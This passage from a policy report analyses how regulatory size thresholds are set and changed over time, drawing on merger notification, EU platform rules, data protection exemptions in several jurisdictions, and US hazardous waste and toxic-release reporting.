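Stapp (2019), in *New Paper Reveals "Stealth" Consolidation But Competitive Effects Remain Hidden*, accepted that the higher threshold led to more mergers but disputed that Wollmann's study showed any harm. Wollmann counted two companies as competitors if they shared an industry code, and those codes are very broad. A review of 80 cartel cases from the 1970s found that in 52 the coded industry was at least 100 times the size of the market affected. Stapp added that the agencies blocked only about 13 mergers a year before the change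 and 9 after, too few to reveal an effect on blocked mergers. Wollmann had acknowledged that the results could not settle which threshold was best, since a higher one lets the agencies spend more time on larger cases.

The broad codes probably do not explain the main finding, because treating companies that do not compete as competitors would tend to hide a difference between the two kinds of merger. But the codes make it hard to know how many of the extra mergers harmed customers.

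*How to Get Away with Merger*, by Wollmann, studies the effects of exempt mergers among kidney dialysis clinics. Dialysis patients need treatment several times a week, so they usually choose a clinic nearby, and a company can gain most of a local market by buying a few clinics. Wollmann found that exempt mergers almost completely avoided enforcement, left fewer competitors, and led to higher hospitalization and death rates. These findings cover only one industry, and markets for software or management consulting may work differently.

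Companies also appear to structure deals to stay below the threshold. *Stealth Acquisitions and Product Market Competition* (Kepler, Naiker and Stewart, 2023) found about 40% more deals just below it than expected. After such deals, competitors' share values and product prices rose, according to a 2021 summary on the CLS Blue Sky Blog. Wollmann had not used bunching as evidence, partly because buyers like round prices; the data included 293 deals at exactly $50 million. Since 2005, however, indexing has usually put the threshold at a less round figure, such as $56.7 million, so a cluster just below it is harder to attribute to rounding.

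The 2019 study may have understated the scale of exempt mergers between competitors, because it left out the roughly 60% of US mergers in which buyers do not publish a price. In *Strategic announcements of nonreportable mergers*, Wollmann found that mergers between competitors also rose in this group after 2001. Deals without a published price became much more common, which suggests that some companies withheld the price to avoid the agencies' attention. Including these deals more than doubled the estimated amount of business that changed hands in exempt mergers between competitors.

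### Online platforms and population

The EU's Digital Services Act of 2022 places its heaviest duties, such as assessing the risks their services pose to society, on online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU. The threshold represents 10% of the EU's population. If the population rises or falls by at least 5% from its 2020 level, the European Commission must reset the threshold to 10% of the new figure, rounded to the nearest million. Unlike the FDIC's index, this one can lower the threshold as well as raise it.

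The EU's population has not yet changed by the 5% needed to adjust the threshold for online platforms. It grew by 2.7 million between 2020 and 2025, according to the European Commission's *Application of Article 33 of Regulation (EU) 2022/2065* (2025), while a 5% change would be more than 22 million people. At that pace, the first adjustment would come in about four decades.

The number of services above the threshold has changed much faster. The Commission designated 19 services in April 2023 and had designated 25 by November 2025, more than it had predicted when it proposed the law. The shopping platform Temu entered the EU market in April 2023 and reported about 93.7 million monthly EU users by October 2024. Services must publish their user numbers every six months, so the Commission can quickly identify those that are growing fast. The Commission says it withdraws a designation only after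 a service has stayed below the threshold for a full year.

The law's reach also depends on who counts as a user. Zalando, a German fashion retailer that sells its own stock alongside other merchants' goods, challenged its designation, but the EU's General Court upheld the designation in September 2025. The Commission also has delegated power to set the method for counting users, according to the text of the law reproduced in legalblog.ie's *Large Platforms & Engines*. A new method could move a service above or below the 45 million threshold without changing the threshold itself.

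The Commission concluded that the threshold captures the services that may cause harm across society. It mainly cited the speed of designation and the range of services designated, including marketplaces, app stores and pornography sites. This is good evidence that the law covers large platforms, but it does not establish whether smaller ones cause comparable harm. The Commission said that AI services could face the same duties if they met the legal definition of a platform or search engine and reached the threshold. It left open whether to revisit its conclusions in a wider evaluation due by November 2027.

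### What each index holds constant

| Index | Rule | What it holds constant | What can still change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer prices | FDIC bank audits | The real size of a bank at the threshold | How many banks exceed it, and how risky each dollar of assets is |
| Gross national product | US merger notification | The threshold's size relative to the economy | How much power a deal below the threshold gives in its own market |
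| Population | EU Digital Services Act | The share of people a service must reach | How long people use a service, and what it does to them |

A price index suits a rule whose purpose depends on real size. California's privacy law uses one for its revenue threshold.

A threshold indexed to the size of the economy rises with real growth as well as inflation, so firms can grow in real terms and stay exempt. That makes sense if a larger economy can absorb a larger failure, which is the best argument for using GDP to adjust the Fed's thresholds for large banks. It makes less sense for merger notification. If national output doubles, two dialysis companies that serve the same town have as much power over their patients as before, but the higher threshold may now exempt their merger.

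None of these indexes tracks risk. Suppose the harm an exempt firm can do is proportional to its size, and that harm per unit of size rises by a fraction r each year while the threshold rises by a fraction g. After t years, the harm the largest exempt firm can do has grown by a factor of ((1 + g)(1 + r))^t. If harm per unit grows 10% a year and the index 5%, that factor is about 4.2 after a decade, compared with about 2.6 under a fixed threshold. Keeping the largest exempt firm's potential harm constant would mean lowering the threshold by about 9% a year, but indexing raises it. A relative threshold for AI models would have the same weakness if it rose with the largest training run while smaller models grew more dangerous.

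## Data protection: exemptions abolished, lowered and raised

Data protection laws control what organizations may do with information about identifiable people. Most require an organization to explain what data it collects, keep it secure and let people see or correct it. Many lawmakers have exempted small organizations from some or all of these duties, measuring size by staff, revenue or the number of people whose data the organization holds. Over the past decade, some of these exemptions have disappeared, some have narrowed and some have widened, although storing and copying data became cheaper everywhere.

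| Law | Metric | First threshold | Latest threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | People in the databases | 5,000 | None since 2017 |
| Australia | Annual turnover | A$3 million | A$3 million |
| European Union | Staff | 250 | 1,000, awaiting final adoption |
| California | Consumers | 50,000 | 100,000 |
| California | Annual revenue | $25 million | $26.6 million |
| Connecticut | Consumers | 100,000 | 35,000 |
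| Montana | Consumers | 50,000 | 25,000 |

The EU exemption covers a single duty, keeping records. The others free a business from all or most of the law.

### Japan ends its exemption

Japan's Act on the Protection of Personal Information, passed in 2003, let the Cabinet exempt businesses that were unlikely to harm anyone, given how much personal data they held and how they used it. The Cabinet exempted businesses whose databases had not held personal data on more than 5,000 people on any day in the previous six months.

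In 2014, a government outline for reforming the act proposed ending the exemption. *The lowdown on Japan's APPI amendment*, by the data services company KLDiscovery, attributes the reform as a whole to growing volumes of data, more breaches and greater public concern about privacy. Japan also wanted the EU to recognize its law as equivalent to European rules, so that companies could send personal data from Europe to Japan without extra paperwork. European law had no comparable exemption from its basic duties. The EU granted the recognition in 2019.

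The Diet, Japan's parliament, passed the amendment in September 2015, and it took effect on May 30, 2017, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis. The amendment removed the exemption from the statute, so the Cabinet also lost its power to set a different threshold. The Tokyo law firm Atsumi & Sakai (2017) reported that the change brought a significant number of companies under the act and that the new regulations contained no other exemption for businesses with little data.

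The amendment required the new privacy regulator to consider small businesses' circumstances when writing guidelines. The guidelines describe simpler security measures for businesses with 100 or fewer workers, unless they hold data on more than 5,000 people or handle data on behalf of others. The old 5,000-person threshold no longer decides whether the law applies, but it remains in the guidance, where it affects how elaborate a small firm's security must be.

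### Australia's exemption since 2000

Australia extended its Privacy Act to private businesses through a law passed in 2000, but exempted most of those with annual turnover of A$3 million or less. The government wanted to spare low-risk businesses the cost of complying. Private health providers, businesses that trade in personal information and contractors to the federal government had to comply whatever their turnover. Even so, more than nine in ten Australian businesses fall below the threshold.

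Parliament has never changed the A$3 million threshold. Consumer prices have roughly doubled since 2000, so a business now reaches it with about half the real turnover it would have needed then. The exemption has therefore eroded in terms of turnover, but it has probably expanded in terms of the data it covers, because a shop or clinic that kept a card index in 2000 may now hold years of purchases, locations and identity documents for everyone who has used its website.

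In 2008 the Australian Law Reform Commission, which advises the government on legislation, recommended abolishing the exemption. The government responded to most of the commission's privacy report the next year. It postponed its response on exemptions and never gave one.

The Attorney-General's Department reconsidered the exemption in a review of the Privacy Act published in February 2023. It argued that small businesses now handle enough personal information online to do real harm, that people expect the same protection from businesses of any size, and that comparable countries manage without such an exemption. The exemption was also an obstacle to EU recognition, the same recognition that Japan had sought. EU regulators had objected to the exemption as early as 2001.

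Business groups replied that small firms have no lawyers or compliance staff, that many hold little more than a list of customers, and that owners were already struggling with other new rules. The Council of Small Business Organisations Australia wanted to keep the exemption. The review partly accepted these arguments and proposed abolishing the exemption only after the government had studied the effects, prepared support with small businesses and made sure they could comply.

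In September 2023 the government agreed in principle to remove the exemption. Bruce Billson, the Australian Small Business and Family Enterprise Ombudsman and the official advocate for small firms, supported the decision in *Ombudsman supports ‘right-sized’ privacy changes for small business* (2023). He said that the public rightly expects businesses of any size to protect personal information, and asked for simple rules, clear advice and a workable timetable.

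The government then left the exemption's removal out of its first package of privacy reforms, which Parliament passed in 2024. By mid-2026 Parliament had still not removed the exemption, according to the IT company AyeTech. But the exemption narrowed on July 1, 2026, when Australia extended its money-laundering law to lawyers, conveyancers and other professions that criminals can use to move money. The Privacy Act already applied to small businesses that must report under that law, so the extension brought in more than 100,000 of them without changing the A$3 million threshold.

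The Privacy Act covers only what these small businesses do in connection with the money-laundering rules, such as copying a client's passport. A two-person law office may therefore have to protect the passport scan under the Act while its marketing list remains exempt. AyeTech tells these businesses that the Act now applies to them in full, which overstates its reach.

### The EU's 250-employee rule

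The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied across the EU since May 2018, binds organizations of every size. Article 30 requires each one to keep a written record of its processing, meaning anything it does with personal data. The record lists the purposes, the kinds of people and data involved, who receives the data and, where possible, when the organization will delete the data. Regulators can ask to see the record. Article 30(5) exempts organizations with fewer than 250 staff unless the processing is likely to put people's rights at risk, is more than occasional, or involves sensitive data such as health information or criminal records.

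The Article 29 Working Party, then the joint body of Europe's data protection regulators, explained in its *Position Paper on the derogations from the obligation to maintain records* that any one of those exceptions is enough to bring the duty back. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2018) made the same point at the time. A bakery with 20 employees pays them every month, so its payroll is not occasional, and its file of sick notes contains health data. The employment law firm Ogletree Deakins concluded that employers of all sizes must keep records on their staff data. Small organizations could leave processing that met none of the exceptions out of their records, but little of what a business does with personal data is occasional, so an exemption that was supposed to help almost every company in Europe gave them very little relief.

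In 2025 the European Commission, which proposes EU laws, set out to change the rule as part of a drive to cut companies' reporting costs. A working document seen by Euronews (2025) would have extended the relief to companies with up to 500 employees, but the proposal published the next day, May 21, set the threshold at 750. The Commission's announcement, carried by the Norwegian site Europalov, described a "cliff-edge" at 250 staff and estimated that the wider package would benefit nearly 38,000 companies just above that size.

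The figure of 750 came from the Commission's general definition of a new category of company, the small mid-cap. The Commission tripled the EU's existing limits for small and medium-sized enterprises, which are fewer than 250 staff and no more than €50 million in turnover or €43 million in assets. This definition has no connection to personal data, though it may be a sensible way to decide which companies need help growing.

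The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, supported simpler record-keeping in their *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 01/2025* (2025). They asked the Commission to explain why it had moved from 500 to 750 employees. They also wanted the exemption to follow the new company definitions, which include financial limits, and to exclude public authorities, according to BABL AI's *EDPB and EDPS Support GDPR Record-Keeping Simplification, Call for Clarifications*. The board's chair, Anu Talus, said that the 250-employee exemption "did not always achieve its goal". Digital rights groups opposed reopening the GDPR at all, because they expected one amendment to lead to others. In November 2025 the Commission proposed much broader changes to it.

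The threshold then rose again. A few member states wanted a larger mid-cap category and prevailed in the Council, where national governments negotiate, according to Agence Europe's *EU Member States want to broaden definition of ‘small mid-caps’*. In September 2025 the Council settled on 1,000 employees, with €200 million in turnover or €172 million in assets, each four times the limit for a medium-sized company. Its members were uneasy enough to prepare a *Draft Council Statement* (2025) declaring that the figure set no precedent for future laws. European Parliament committees backed the same numbers, according to the Parliament's *Simplified rules for small “mid-cap” companies*, and one of the lead negotiators wanted future proposals to reuse the definition. By then the Commission had also proposed mid-cap relief for the EU's AI rules.

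Parliament and Council agreed on a text in June 2026. Parliament adopted it on November 24 by 572 votes to 44, with 42 abstentions, as Radiocor's *Imprese* reported. The European Parliament's *Plenary round-up* (2026) said in late November that the package would take effect once the Council had formally adopted it.

The agreed text, printed in the Council of the European Union's *Omnibus IV* (2026), exempts organizations with fewer than 1,000 staff from keeping records of their data processing, except for two kinds. They must still record processing that is likely to create a high risk, which is the same test that already requires a formal impact assessment. They must also record processing that is part of their core business and requires them to appoint a data protection officer, a specialist on staff or under contract who monitors compliance. Companies need such an officer if they track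 people or handle sensitive data on a large scale. An organization that does either kind of processing has to record only that processing.

The new exceptions probably matter more than the higher threshold. Small and medium-sized enterprises make up 99% of EU companies, so raising the threshold from 250 to 1,000 can reach at most about 1% of them. The old exceptions denied relief to much of the other 99%. The new text drops the rule that any data processing that is more than occasional requires a record, and its preamble explains that handling staff health data to meet employment law does not by itself count as high risk. A small bakery can therefore stop keeping records of its payroll processing. Lawmakers could have given it that relief without raising the threshold.

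The preamble excludes public authorities, as the regulators wanted, but they did not get the financial limits. The mid-cap definition caps turnover or assets, whereas the record-keeping exemption depends only on staff numbers, so a company with 900 employees and €5 billion in turnover would qualify. The Commission must review the mid-cap thresholds within five years, taking account of inflation and market developments.

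### California doubles its consumer threshold

The California Consumer Privacy Act of 2018 applies to a business that meets any one of three tests. The original tests were annual revenue above $25 million; data on at least 50,000 consumers, households or devices; and at least half of revenue from selling personal information. The second test was broader than it looks, because a website that recorded the devices of 137 new Californian visitors a day would reach 50,000 in a year. In 2019 the state's attorney general estimated that the law would cover between about 15,000 and several hundred thousand businesses.

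Voters changed the test in November 2020 by approving Proposition 24, which took full effect in 2023. It raised the threshold to 100,000 consumers or households, stopped counting devices, and counted only data that a business buys, sells or shares, not data it merely receives. The measure came from Alastair Mactaggart, a property developer whose campaign for a privacy initiative had pushed the legislature to pass the 2018 law. It widened the exemption while giving consumers new rights and creating a dedicated enforcement agency, and the relief for small businesses made the package easier to defend.

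Proposition 24 also made it difficult to widen the exemption further. The legislature can amend the law by majority vote only if the change furthers its purpose of protecting privacy, so a bill that raised the threshold again could face a challenge in court. The rule resembles the restriction that Congress placed on the NLRB's thresholds in 1959, although lawyers could dispute whether relief for small businesses serves the law's purpose.

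California's revenue threshold rises with consumer prices in January of odd-numbered years. The first adjustment, in January 2025, raised it by 6.5%, from $25 million to $26.625 million. Prices had risen by about 25% since the law passed in 2018, so adjusting for all of that inflation would have raised the threshold to about $31 million. Indexing therefore preserves a small erosion of California's threshold, whereas the FDIC's indexing preserved an increase larger than inflation.

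### Connecticut and Montana lower theirs

Connecticut's Data Privacy Act, passed in 2022, originally covered organizations that handled the data of at least 100,000 residents, or of 25,000 if they earned more than a quarter of their revenue from selling personal data. A 2025 amendment, Senate Bill 1295, cut the general threshold to 35,000 from July 1, 2026. According to the law firm Snell & Wilmer, the amendment also abolished the minimum for organizations that sell personal data or handle sensitive data, so a business that sells a single resident's data can fall under the law.

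The amendment adopted some recommendations from two reports by the state's attorney general, who enforces the act, according to American Legal Blogger (2025). The new threshold matches those in Delaware, New Hampshire, Maryland and Rhode Island. Connecticut had been one of the first states to act, and its original threshold looked lenient once later states had settled on a lower one.

The amendment also widened the definition of sensitive data to include government identification numbers, so a small online business that stores customers' driver's license numbers can lose its exemption (WilmerHale, *Connecticut Amends Its Data Privacy Act to Increase Data Protections*, 2026). Staff files do not have the same effect as in Europe, because the act protects people only in their personal and household lives (Della Camera, *Connecticut Data Privacy Act*, 2026). Connecticut can therefore apply its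 rule on sensitive data to businesses of every size without covering every employer.

Montana passed its privacy law in 2023 with a threshold of 50,000 residents, half the number in Connecticut's law at the time, because Montana has only about 1.1 million people. In 2025 it halved the threshold to 25,000, effective that October. For businesses that earn over a quarter of their revenue from selling data, it cut the threshold from 25,000 to 15,000. Daniel Zolnikov, a Republican state senator, sponsored both the original law and the amendment.

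State thresholds look low because they count only the state's own residents. A company with customers spread evenly across the United States would need a large national customer base to reach any state's threshold.

| State | Threshold | Share of state's residents | National customers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, 2020 | 50,000 | 0.13% | About 0.4 million |
| California, 2023 | 100,000 | 0.25% | About 0.9 million |
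| Connecticut, 2023 | 100,000 | 2.7% | About 9 million |
| Connecticut, 2026 | 35,000 | 1.0% | About 3 million |
| Montana, 2024 | 50,000 | 4.4% | About 15 million |
| Montana, 2025 | 25,000 | 2.2% | About 7.5 million |

California's threshold, though doubled, still covers much smaller national companies than the lowered thresholds in Connecticut and Montana. This comparison leaves out California's revenue test and the separate rules for companies that sell data, which cover some businesses below these thresholds. Before the 2025 amendments, a company could hold ordinary data on 8 million Americans without meeting the general threshold in either Connecticut or Montana.

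### Staff, turnover and the harm a data leak can do

Staff numbers and turnover are a better guide to how easily an organization can afford compliance than to how many people it could hurt, because storing another million records takes hardly any extra labor. In 2024 criminals leaked names, addresses and Social Security numbers stolen from National Public Data, a Florida background-check company. Its owner ran it from home, and it took in about $1.2 million in 2023. The company said in its bankruptcy filing that hundreds of millions of people might be affected.

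A company like this would fall far below the EU's staff threshold and Australia's turnover threshold, but exceptions in both laws would still cover it. Australia's exemption does not apply to businesses that trade in personal information, and the EU would require records because the company handles sensitive data on a large scale. These exceptions identify dangerous small firms better than the thresholds do, but they miss some. An Australian app with two million users and A$2 million in turnover can still be exempt if it keeps their data to itself, even though thieves could steal the data. Such cases show that size can be a very bad guide to privacy harm, but they do not show how often it is.

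The number of people in a database comes closer to what Bradford recommends, a metric that grows with the benefit of the rule, but it treats a mailing list and a medical file alike. Suppose compliance costs a business $5,000 a year and prevents an average of 10 cents of annual harm for each person on a mailing list but $5 for each person with a medical record. Regulation is then worthwhile above 50,000 people for the mailing list and above 1,000 for the medical records. A single threshold of 35,000 would cover some mailing lists that are too small to justify the cost and exempt some medical databases that are large enough to justify it. Connecticut's law fits this reasoning better because it has a general threshold but no minimum for sensitive data, although it therefore also covers businesses that hold only a few sensitive records.

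Whether an exemption narrows or expands also depends on what its threshold measures. As storage gets cheaper, businesses of every size hold data on more people. More of them then exceed a threshold based on the number of people whose data they hold, so the exemption narrows. With a threshold based on staff numbers, the same businesses stay exempt while holding more data, so more of the potential harm falls outside the rule.

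Lawmakers keep using staff and turnover partly because every business already knows them. Counting people is harder, because one customer may appear three times under different email addresses, and a website may have to collect more information about its visitors to find out which of them live in Connecticut. Regulators also have little idea whom a law covers when its threshold is a count of people, as California's very wide range of estimates shows. Texas avoided the problem by exempting any business that the Small Business Administration classes as small, although even these businesses need consent to sell sensitive data. In some industries the agency's size standards allow as many as 1,500 employees. The agency lengthened its averaging period for receipts in 2019, and that change later helped determine which growing companies were exempt from Texas privacy law.

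The EU has already debated which metric to use. In its 2012 draft of the GDPR, the Commission proposed requiring companies with 250 or more employees to appoint a data protection officer. In 2014, Parliament voted to replace the staff count with a threshold of 5,000 people whose data a company processes in any 12 months, the same number that Japan was about to abandon. The final law instead requires an officer wherever a company's core business involves tracking people or handling sensitive data on a large scale, and leaves regulators and courts to define "large scale". The 2026 text borrows that test to limit the new exemption for companies with fewer than 1,000 staff. A furniture retailer with 900 employees and five million online customers might still be allowed to stop recording how it uses their ordinary account data, because processing that data is incidental to selling furniture.

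## Hazardous waste and toxic releases

Weight thresholds, like those that count the people in a database, are a poor measure of potential harm, because a kilogram of cyanide can do far more damage than a kilogram of used solvent. US environmental regulators responded by setting much lower thresholds for the most dangerous substances, and over time they lowered some general thresholds too. Each change came from a decision by Congress or the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), not from inflation.

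### A high threshold to begin with

Congress passed the Resource Conservation and Recovery Act in 1976, after badly run dumps had poisoned wells and injured workers. The act required EPA to regulate hazardous waste from the site that produces it to its final disposal. A fully regulated site must get an identification number, store its waste safely and send it only to licensed facilities. Each shipment must carry a manifest, a form that lists its contents and destination.

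In 1978 EPA proposed exempting sites that produced less than 100 kg of hazardous waste a month, and it then gathered estimates of how many sites there were. According to the final rule, *Hazardous Waste Management System* (1980), about 760,000 sites produced some 60 million tons a year. The 74% of sites below 100 kg a month produced 0.23% of the waste, and the 91% below 1,000 kg produced about 1%. Most of the small sites were outside manufacturing, and many were gas stations and repair garages.

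EPA estimated that regulating every site would take 1,100 to 1,200 more staff-years than it and the states would have in 1981. Exempting sites below 100 kg would cut the shortfall to 200–300 staff-years, and exempting those below 1,000 kg would cut it to less than 100. EPA chose 1,000 kg, ten times the threshold it had proposed, so that it could concentrate on the sites that produced 99% of the waste.

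Exempt sites still had to use a state-approved disposal facility, but an ordinary town landfill was enough. EPA expected other garbage to dilute the hazardous waste by at least 100 to 1.

EPA set the threshold at 1,000 kg a month without claiming that this was a safe amount. It reviewed 11 incidents in which batches of less than 1,000 kg had caused injury or damage at managed facilities. Nine involved a single 55-gallon drum of flammable, corrosive or reactive waste. A full drum holds about 200 kg, so a site could throw out four a month and stay below the 1,000 kg threshold, but even one would exceed a 100 kg threshold. EPA concluded that a 100 kg threshold would protect people and the environment better, and announced that within two to five years it would start work on lowering the threshold.

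### What Congress had to go on

In September 1982, before EPA had acted, the House voted 183 to 148 against an amendment to preserve the exemption, according to *Hazardous Waste Regulation*, a voting record kept by the League of Conservation Voters, an environmental campaign group.

Representative James Florio, who chaired a House subcommittee, then asked Congress's audit agency, the General Accounting Office (GAO), where the exempt waste was going. Auditors visited 48 businesses in four states for GAO's *Information On Disposal Practices Of Generators Of Small Quantities Of Hazardous Wastes* (1983) and found that 43 produced hazardous waste. Of these, 23 recycled it or used specialist handlers, 11 poured some down the sewer and 9 sent some to ordinary landfills. GAO warned that the sample was too small to represent the country.

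Other evidence was mixed. Los Angeles County inspected truckloads at two landfills and found insignificant amounts of hazardous waste. The US Chamber of Commerce telephoned 40 small producers and found that 87% sent their hazardous waste to landfills. Officials in the four states knew of no injuries to landfill workers from hazardous waste. A waste industry association collected 46 cases of safety or health problems, but it had incomplete information on where the waste came from, and some of the waste seemed to come from households.

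The Heritage Foundation's *For Hazardous Waste Policy, Washington Is the Real Hazard* (1983) opposed new federal rules, arguing that they would burden small firms, encourage illegal dumping and swamp EPA with paperwork, and that state and local governments should decide instead. GAO found that 42 states and the District of Columbia were already stricter than the federal government. Seventeen states had lower thresholds or none.

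*The Current Federal-State Hazardous Waste Program*, a chapter in a 1983 report by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, criticized many of EPA's exemptions as unrelated to how hazardous the waste was. It warned that town landfills might fail to contain exempt waste. The House committee that handled the bill similarly reasoned that waste is hazardous because of its properties, whatever its volume.

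In November 1984 President Reagan signed amendments that ordered EPA to regulate sites producing between 100 and 1,000 kg of hazardous waste a month. Congress acted on little evidence of actual harm and before EPA had finished the first large survey of small producers. EPA's own statement that a 100 kg threshold would be safer was probably more persuasive than the few documented injuries, and stricter state laws made the change less drastic.

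Congress gave EPA until March 31, 1986, to issue a rule. If EPA missed the deadline, rules written into the statute would apply automatically (a "hammer" provision). The deadline may not have sped up the work much, because EPA had told GAO in 1983 that it expected to finish a rule in about 1986. But EPA could no longer drop the plan or keep the 1,000 kg threshold. It published the final rule a week before the deadline.

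### More sites, little more waste

EPA's *Hazardous Waste Management System* (1985), the proposed version of the new rule, reported the survey results. The survey found that the largest sites were fewer and produced far more waste than EPA had thought.

| Hazardous waste per month | Sites, 1980 estimate | Share of waste, 1980 | Sites, 1985 estimate | Share of waste, 1985 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 100 kg | 563,000 (74%) | 0.23% | 455,000 (71%) | 0.07% |
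| 100–1,000 kg | 132,000 (17%) | 0.8% | 175,000 (27%) | 0.3% |
| Over 1,000 kg | 65,000 (9%) | 99% | Under 14,000 (2%) | 99.6% |

In the congressional debate, the Heritage Foundation put the small producers' share of the waste at 5%, and the League of Conservation Voters' *1983 Scorecard Vote* (1983) put it at 8%. The survey found that it was less than 0.4%. By the survey's figures, lowering the threshold to 100 kg raised the number of regulated sites from about 14,000 to 189,000, but the share of waste regulated only from 99.6% to 99.9%.

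Weight alone understates the benefit of covering smaller sites, because large sites already had to use licensed facilities, while smaller ones could send the same kinds of waste to a town landfill. The 100–1,000 kg group produced about 760,000 tons a year, and EPA judged that waste from small producers together posed substantial risks.

EPA also argued that each small site posed less risk than a large one, because a bigger spill of the same waste does more damage. It acknowledged that this might conflict with the House committee's view that volume does not matter. It used the argument to justify lighter paperwork for the newly regulated sites, but left most of the safety requirements in place. More than 85% of these sites had fewer than 50 employees.

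EPA's final rule, *Hazardous Waste Management System* (1986), required sites producing 100–1,000 kg of hazardous waste a month to use licensed facilities and manifests. It exempted them from filing reports every two years and writing a full emergency plan, and let them store waste for 180 days instead of 90. This middle category reduced the jump in requirements that a growing business would otherwise have faced at 100 kg. The Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1986) reported that the rule would affect about 100,000 businesses, including dry cleaners, printers and service stations.

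EPA left sites producing less than 100 kg of hazardous waste mostly exempt, although Congress had allowed it to regulate them if it found that necessary to protect health or the environment. In 2015, EPA estimated in *Hazardous Waste Generator Improvements* that these sites made up 293,000–470,000 of the country's 353,000–543,000 producers of hazardous waste, or more than four-fifths.

EPA's *Hazardous Waste Generator Improvements Rule* (2016) widened the exemption slightly without changing the threshold. It lets a site keep its status through one unusual event a year, such as clearing out a storeroom, even if the waste pushes it over the limit that month.

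### One kilogram for the most poisonous waste

Many commenters on EPA's 1978 proposal wanted thresholds that varied with the danger of each waste. EPA replied that it could not calculate them. The harm from a given amount depends on how long the waste lasts, how deep the groundwater lies, what happens to the waste after disposal and who drinks the water nearby. Ranking hundreds of wastes by danger would also have taken too much subjective judgment.

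The agency settled for a short list of acutely hazardous wastes, mostly discarded chemicals that can kill people in low doses. A site that produces more than 1 kg of these in a month has the same duties as one that produces 1,000 kg of other hazardous waste. Congress did not change this threshold in 1984, and it still appeared in the *Hazardous Waste Generator Summary Table* (2019), a guide by the environmental consultancy CEC.

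Bradford's model shows why a lower threshold makes sense for such waste. The pollution rule in the earlier example was worthwhile above 50 tons. If the pollutant were 100 times as harmful, the same rule would be worthwhile above about 0.4 tons. The threshold should fall roughly in proportion to the harm per ton, even though compliance costs the same.

A short list is simple to apply but can be crude. Nicotine was on the list, so a drugstore that threw out more than a kilogram of nicotine gum in a month could face the duties of a large producer. In 2019 EPA took over-the-counter nicotine products off the list.

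### A schedule of falling thresholds

Congress passed the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act in 1986, two years after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The act requires industrial sites with at least ten full-time employees to report each year how much of each listed chemical they release into the air, water and land. EPA publishes the reports in the Toxics Release Inventory so people can find out what nearby plants emit.

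Whether a site must report depends on how much of a chemical it handles. Congress wrote three falling thresholds into the act for chemicals that a site manufactures or processes:

| Year of activity | Threshold | Report due |
|---|---|---|
| 1987 | 75,000 pounds | July 1988 |
| 1988 | 50,000 pounds | July 1989 |
| 1989 onward | 25,000 pounds | July 1990 and every year after |

A plant that processed 60,000 pounds of a solvent every year owed no report for 1987 but had to file one for 1988. A plant that processed 30,000 pounds first had to report for 1989. Sites that only used a chemical, for instance to clean machinery, had a threshold of 10,000 pounds from the start.

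The schedule gave EPA and the smaller sites time to learn the system, as EPA's high starting threshold did for hazardous waste, but the reporting thresholds then fell automatically. The legislative inertia that Galvin and Hacker described usually protects an exemption that has grown too wide. Under a schedule, it works against the exempt firms, because they would need a new law to stop the threshold from falling. For hazardous waste, EPA had announced that it intended to lower the threshold, but the reduction became certain only when Congress set a deadline by law.

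A schedule requires lawmakers to know in advance where the threshold should end up. This one stopped at 25,000 pounds, still far too high for chemicals that do harm in tiny amounts.

### Chemicals that build up in the body

Some chemicals break down slowly and accumulate in the bodies of animals and people. Mercury that settles in a lake becomes more concentrated at each step of the food chain, so people who eat the fish get a much higher dose than one would expect from the level in the water. Small releases add up over many years, so a site can contribute to the problem while handling far less than 25,000 pounds.

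The 1986 act let EPA change the thresholds, including for particular classes of chemicals, as long as the reports still covered a substantial majority of each chemical's total releases from the sites subject to the law. Congress thus limited how far EPA could widen the exemption without setting that limit in pounds.

EPA used this power in 1999 to lower the thresholds for persistent chemicals, starting with reports for 2000.

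| Chemical | Amount a site can handle in a year before it must report |
|---|---|
| Most listed chemicals, if manufactured or processed | 25,000 pounds |
| Lead (added in 2001) | 100 pounds |
| Mercury | 10 pounds |
| Dioxins | 0.1 gram |

The threshold for dioxins, which are highly toxic by-products of burning and some chemical processes, is more than 100 million times lower than the general threshold. The 2023 US executive order on AI similarly set a lower compute threshold for models trained mainly on biological data, though the difference was smaller.

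For the persistent chemicals, EPA also ended an exemption that would have weakened the new thresholds. Sites could normally ignore a chemical that made up less than 1% of a mixture, or less than 0.1% if it was a known or suspected cause of cancer, as lead is. A plant handling a million pounds of a material that was 0.05% lead could therefore have left 500 pounds of lead out of its calculation, five times the new threshold.

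### The short form, 2006–2009

The same delegated power could widen an exemption. Since 1995 EPA had let sites file a short form, called Form A, for chemicals they released in small amounts. The form named the chemical and the site but gave no quantities, according to EHS Today's *EPA Eases Requirements for Toxics Reporting*. Sites could not use it for persistent chemicals.

EPA's *Toxics Release Inventory Burden Reduction Final Rule* (2006) let sites use the short form for a chemical if they managed up to 5,000 pounds of it as waste in a year, including what they recycled, burned for energy or treated. They could release no more than 2,000 pounds of that into the environment, four times the old limit of 500 pounds, according to GAO. EPA had first proposed allowing releases of up to 5,000 pounds. The final rule also let sites use the short form for some persistent chemicals, excluding dioxins,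 if they released none of them.

EPA wanted to reduce paperwork and hoped the separate limit on releases would encourage sites to recycle or treat their waste instead of disposing of it. The threshold for reporting at all stayed at 25,000 pounds.

GAO warned in *Toxic Chemical Releases* (2007) that an EPA rule could cause many communities to lose information about local pollution. The rule could remove the details from more than 22,000 of nearly 90,000 reports and let more than 3,500 sites stop reporting any quantities, according to EHS Today's *GAO: OMB Drove EPA to Rush Toxic Release Rule*. GAO also found that EPA had rushed the rule to meet a deadline from the White House budget office.

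The loss looks much smaller in pounds. Even if each of the 22,000 reports had covered a full 2,000 pounds of releases, they would have totaled 44 million pounds, or about 1% of the roughly 4 billion pounds in the inventory each year. But the inventory exists partly to tell people about nearby plants, and that 1% can include everything a town's only factory emits. For people living near such a factory, the share of reports that kept their details mattered more than the share of pounds.

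After members introduced bills to reverse the rule, Congress did so through the Omnibus Appropriations Act of 2009, according to EPA's *TRI Burden Reduction Rule*. The act restored the 500-pound limit and again required sites to file the full form for every persistent chemical. The wider exemption had applied to two years of reports.

### PFAS and automatic listing

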